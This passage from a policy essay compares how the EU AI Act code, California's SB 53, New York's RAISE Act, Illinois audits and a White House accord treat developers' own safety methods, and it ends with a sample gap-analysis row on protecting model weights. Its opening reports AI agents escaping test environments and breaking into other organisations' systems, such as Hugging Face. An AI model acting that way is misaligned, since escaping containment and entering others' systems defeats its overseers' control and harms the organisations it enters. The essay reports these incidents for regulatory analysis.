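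Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in November that all the companies had replied and that officials were studying the answers. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission had already written to OpenAI and Anthropic again, on 6 November, about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed.

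OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, so signing doesn't spare a company from detailed questions when something goes wrong. Both had also filed incident reports, but according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. That is a serious problem for a regulator that relies on a developer's account of its own method.

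It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the law generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and that experts doubted it applied. A Commission official thought it could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. At the time of the report, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. In November, Virkkunen said only that the Commission could open investigations. A developer outside the code still can't tell from this how good its alternative has to be.

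### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Each company must write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside assessors.

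First, the developer must describe how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The statute doesn't name a standard or require the developer to adopt one. It also doesn't require the developer to state which editions it uses, list exceptions or provide a gap analysis. A developer that relies entirely on its own procedures therefore doesn't have to show that they are equivalent to any standard.

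SB 53 is stricter about whether developers follow their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that doesn't. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which matters because outsiders will rarely see a company skip one of its own tests.

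In California, a developer can change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The operator of an American nuclear plant, by contrast, needs approval before reducing a quality commitment. A Californian developer could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish its justification weeks later. The justification would still be useful, because journalists and rival companies could compare the two versions, but nobody has the power to reject it.

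The law has one clear rule for substitutes, which covers only the reporting of serious incidents. Developers must normally report these to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent" to California's or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal document instead.

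This arrangement avoids several common problems with self-defined equivalents. The state, not the developer, decides whether the two sets of requirements are equivalent. The developer must also choose in advance, so it can't wait for an incident and then pick the easier rule. If it breaks the federal requirements after making the declaration, it also breaks California law, even if the federal document is only voluntary guidance. The Office must withdraw the designation if the document stops meeting the conditions.

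### Could a thin framework comply?

Critics argue that a developer could satisfy SB 53 with a framework that commits it to very little. A company could write, "We monitor relevant standards and incorporate them where appropriate," which arguably describes its approach to standards. The attorney general could reply that the sentence has too little content to count as a description, but the law doesn't specify how much detail a framework needs.

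The penalties may even encourage companies to write vague frameworks, which carry less legal risk but are far less useful to the public. A company that promises to have two outside laboratories test every new model breaks the law if it uses only one. If it had promised "appropriate external testing" instead, it could use one laboratory, or perhaps none, and argue that this was appropriate.

A dispute in February 2026 was about this kind of wording. Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. To enforce the law, an official would first have had to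 decide what OpenAI's wording meant.

Defenders of the law reply that California couldn't have required developers to follow agreed safety standards, because none exist for the most important decisions, such as when a model needs special safeguards. They argue that the state should first make companies write down what they do, and then learn from the results. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to key definitions every year, starting in 2027.

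The defenders are right about danger thresholds, but not about the whole framework. Standards for information security and internal audit have existed for years. California could have asked each developer to name which editions of these standards it follows and list its exceptions, without choosing a standard for anyone. A company that followed no standard could at least have told readers so.

### New York, Illinois and two more Californian laws

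New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was stricter when legislators passed it in 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have given officials a required level of safety, though an imprecise one, for judging a company's own method. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with rules modelled on California's, including a requirement to publish a framework.

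Some differences remain. Developers in New York must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A permanent office could gradually learn what a good framework looks like by comparing those of several companies. This would be harder for a prosecutor who sees only suspected violations.

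Under California's SB 53, officials may have no way of knowing whether a company follows its framework unless an employee speaks up or something goes wrong. Illinois's SB 315 addresses this weakness by adding independent audits. But if the auditor checks a company against the company's own framework, a company whose framework requires little could pass easily. The audit would show that the company did what it promised, but not whether the promise was as good as a recognised standard.

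The quality of an audit also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, as the Gujarat experiment suggested. Two Californian laws from 2026 deal with outside checkers:

- **AB 1405** concerns the auditors themselves. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, designed it around a public register of AI auditors, a way for people to report misconduct and limits on conflicts of interest.
- **SB 813** concerns private organisations that would verify AI developers' safety work with the state's recognition. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in 2025, a developer with a certificate would also have had a defence against some injury lawsuits.

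That legal defence would have made the verifier's standards very important. If competing verifiers each wrote their own criteria, a developer could look for the most lenient verifier. The state would then have to judge whether the verifiers' criteria were equivalent, which might be no easier than judging the developers' methods directly.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

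The accord could still change what companies do, particularly at a company that has no internal audit. But an auditor working under it would face the same question as one in Illinois, because "internal controls" could mean the company's own procedures or an outside standard. The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What a developer with its own method must do | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
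| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Show that its measures are adequate, for example through a gap analysis against the code | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and justify material changes | Attorney general, after a suspected violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a similar framework and follow it | New office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
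| White House accord | Keep the promises it made on controls, audit and board oversight | External auditor | None |

For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum penalty would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Only the EU asks the developer to persuade a regulator that its method is good enough.

### One row of a gap analysis

The developer and results in the example below are invented, but the measure and its objective come from the EU code. In a full gap analysis, these entries would form one row of a long table.

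| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Listed measure | Encrypt model weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside a computer (July 2025 code, Appendix 4.2, point 3) |
| Objective | Prevent unauthorised access to the weights while they are stored or moving |
| Developer's substitute | The same encryption, but with the keys in a central group of tamper-resistant devices. A server gets a key for one hour after proving that it is running approved software. Two employees must approve any change to these rules |
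| Evidence | A scan found encryption on all 3,000 drives that hold weights. Six months of logs show keys going only to approved servers. Testers tried 12 ways of getting a key without permission, and one worked |
| Who checked it | The developer's internal auditors did the scan and read the logs. An outside security firm, which the developer chose and paid, ran the attacks at two of its five sites |
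| Remaining gap | The successful attack used an old backup server that kept a key on its disk. The developer has moved the weights off that server and will shut it down by 31 March. Nobody has tested the other three sites |

The developer has kept the encryption and changed only where it stores the keys, so a reviewer can concentrate on the storage. Storing keys centrally makes it easier to cancel one quickly across thousands of servers. It also creates a new target, because an attacker who controlled the central devices could unlock every copy of the weights. This disadvantage is smaller than it looks, since a thief needs only one complete copy of a model.

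The scan is good evidence of encryption if the developer's list of drives is complete. The logs are weaker evidence because they record only the keys that the central system released, so they would not show the copy on the backup server. The attack test found that copy, which is a good reason to pay for such tests. But the 11 failed attacks don't give a failure rate, because a real attacker would look for the weakest route and keep trying it.

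A reviewer would also need to read this row alongside the others. The substitute relies on two employees not to approve a dangerous change together. If the developer had also replaced the code's background checks with something weaker, both substitutes would depend on the same people. This row also doesn't cover weights that a server has decrypted to run the model. The code covers those under a separate objective.

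Using the row, the AI Office could ask for attack tests at the other three sites and for proof, after 31 March, that the backup server is gone. If the developer had written only that its security was "aligned with ISO 27001", the Office would have had no reason to ask about the server.
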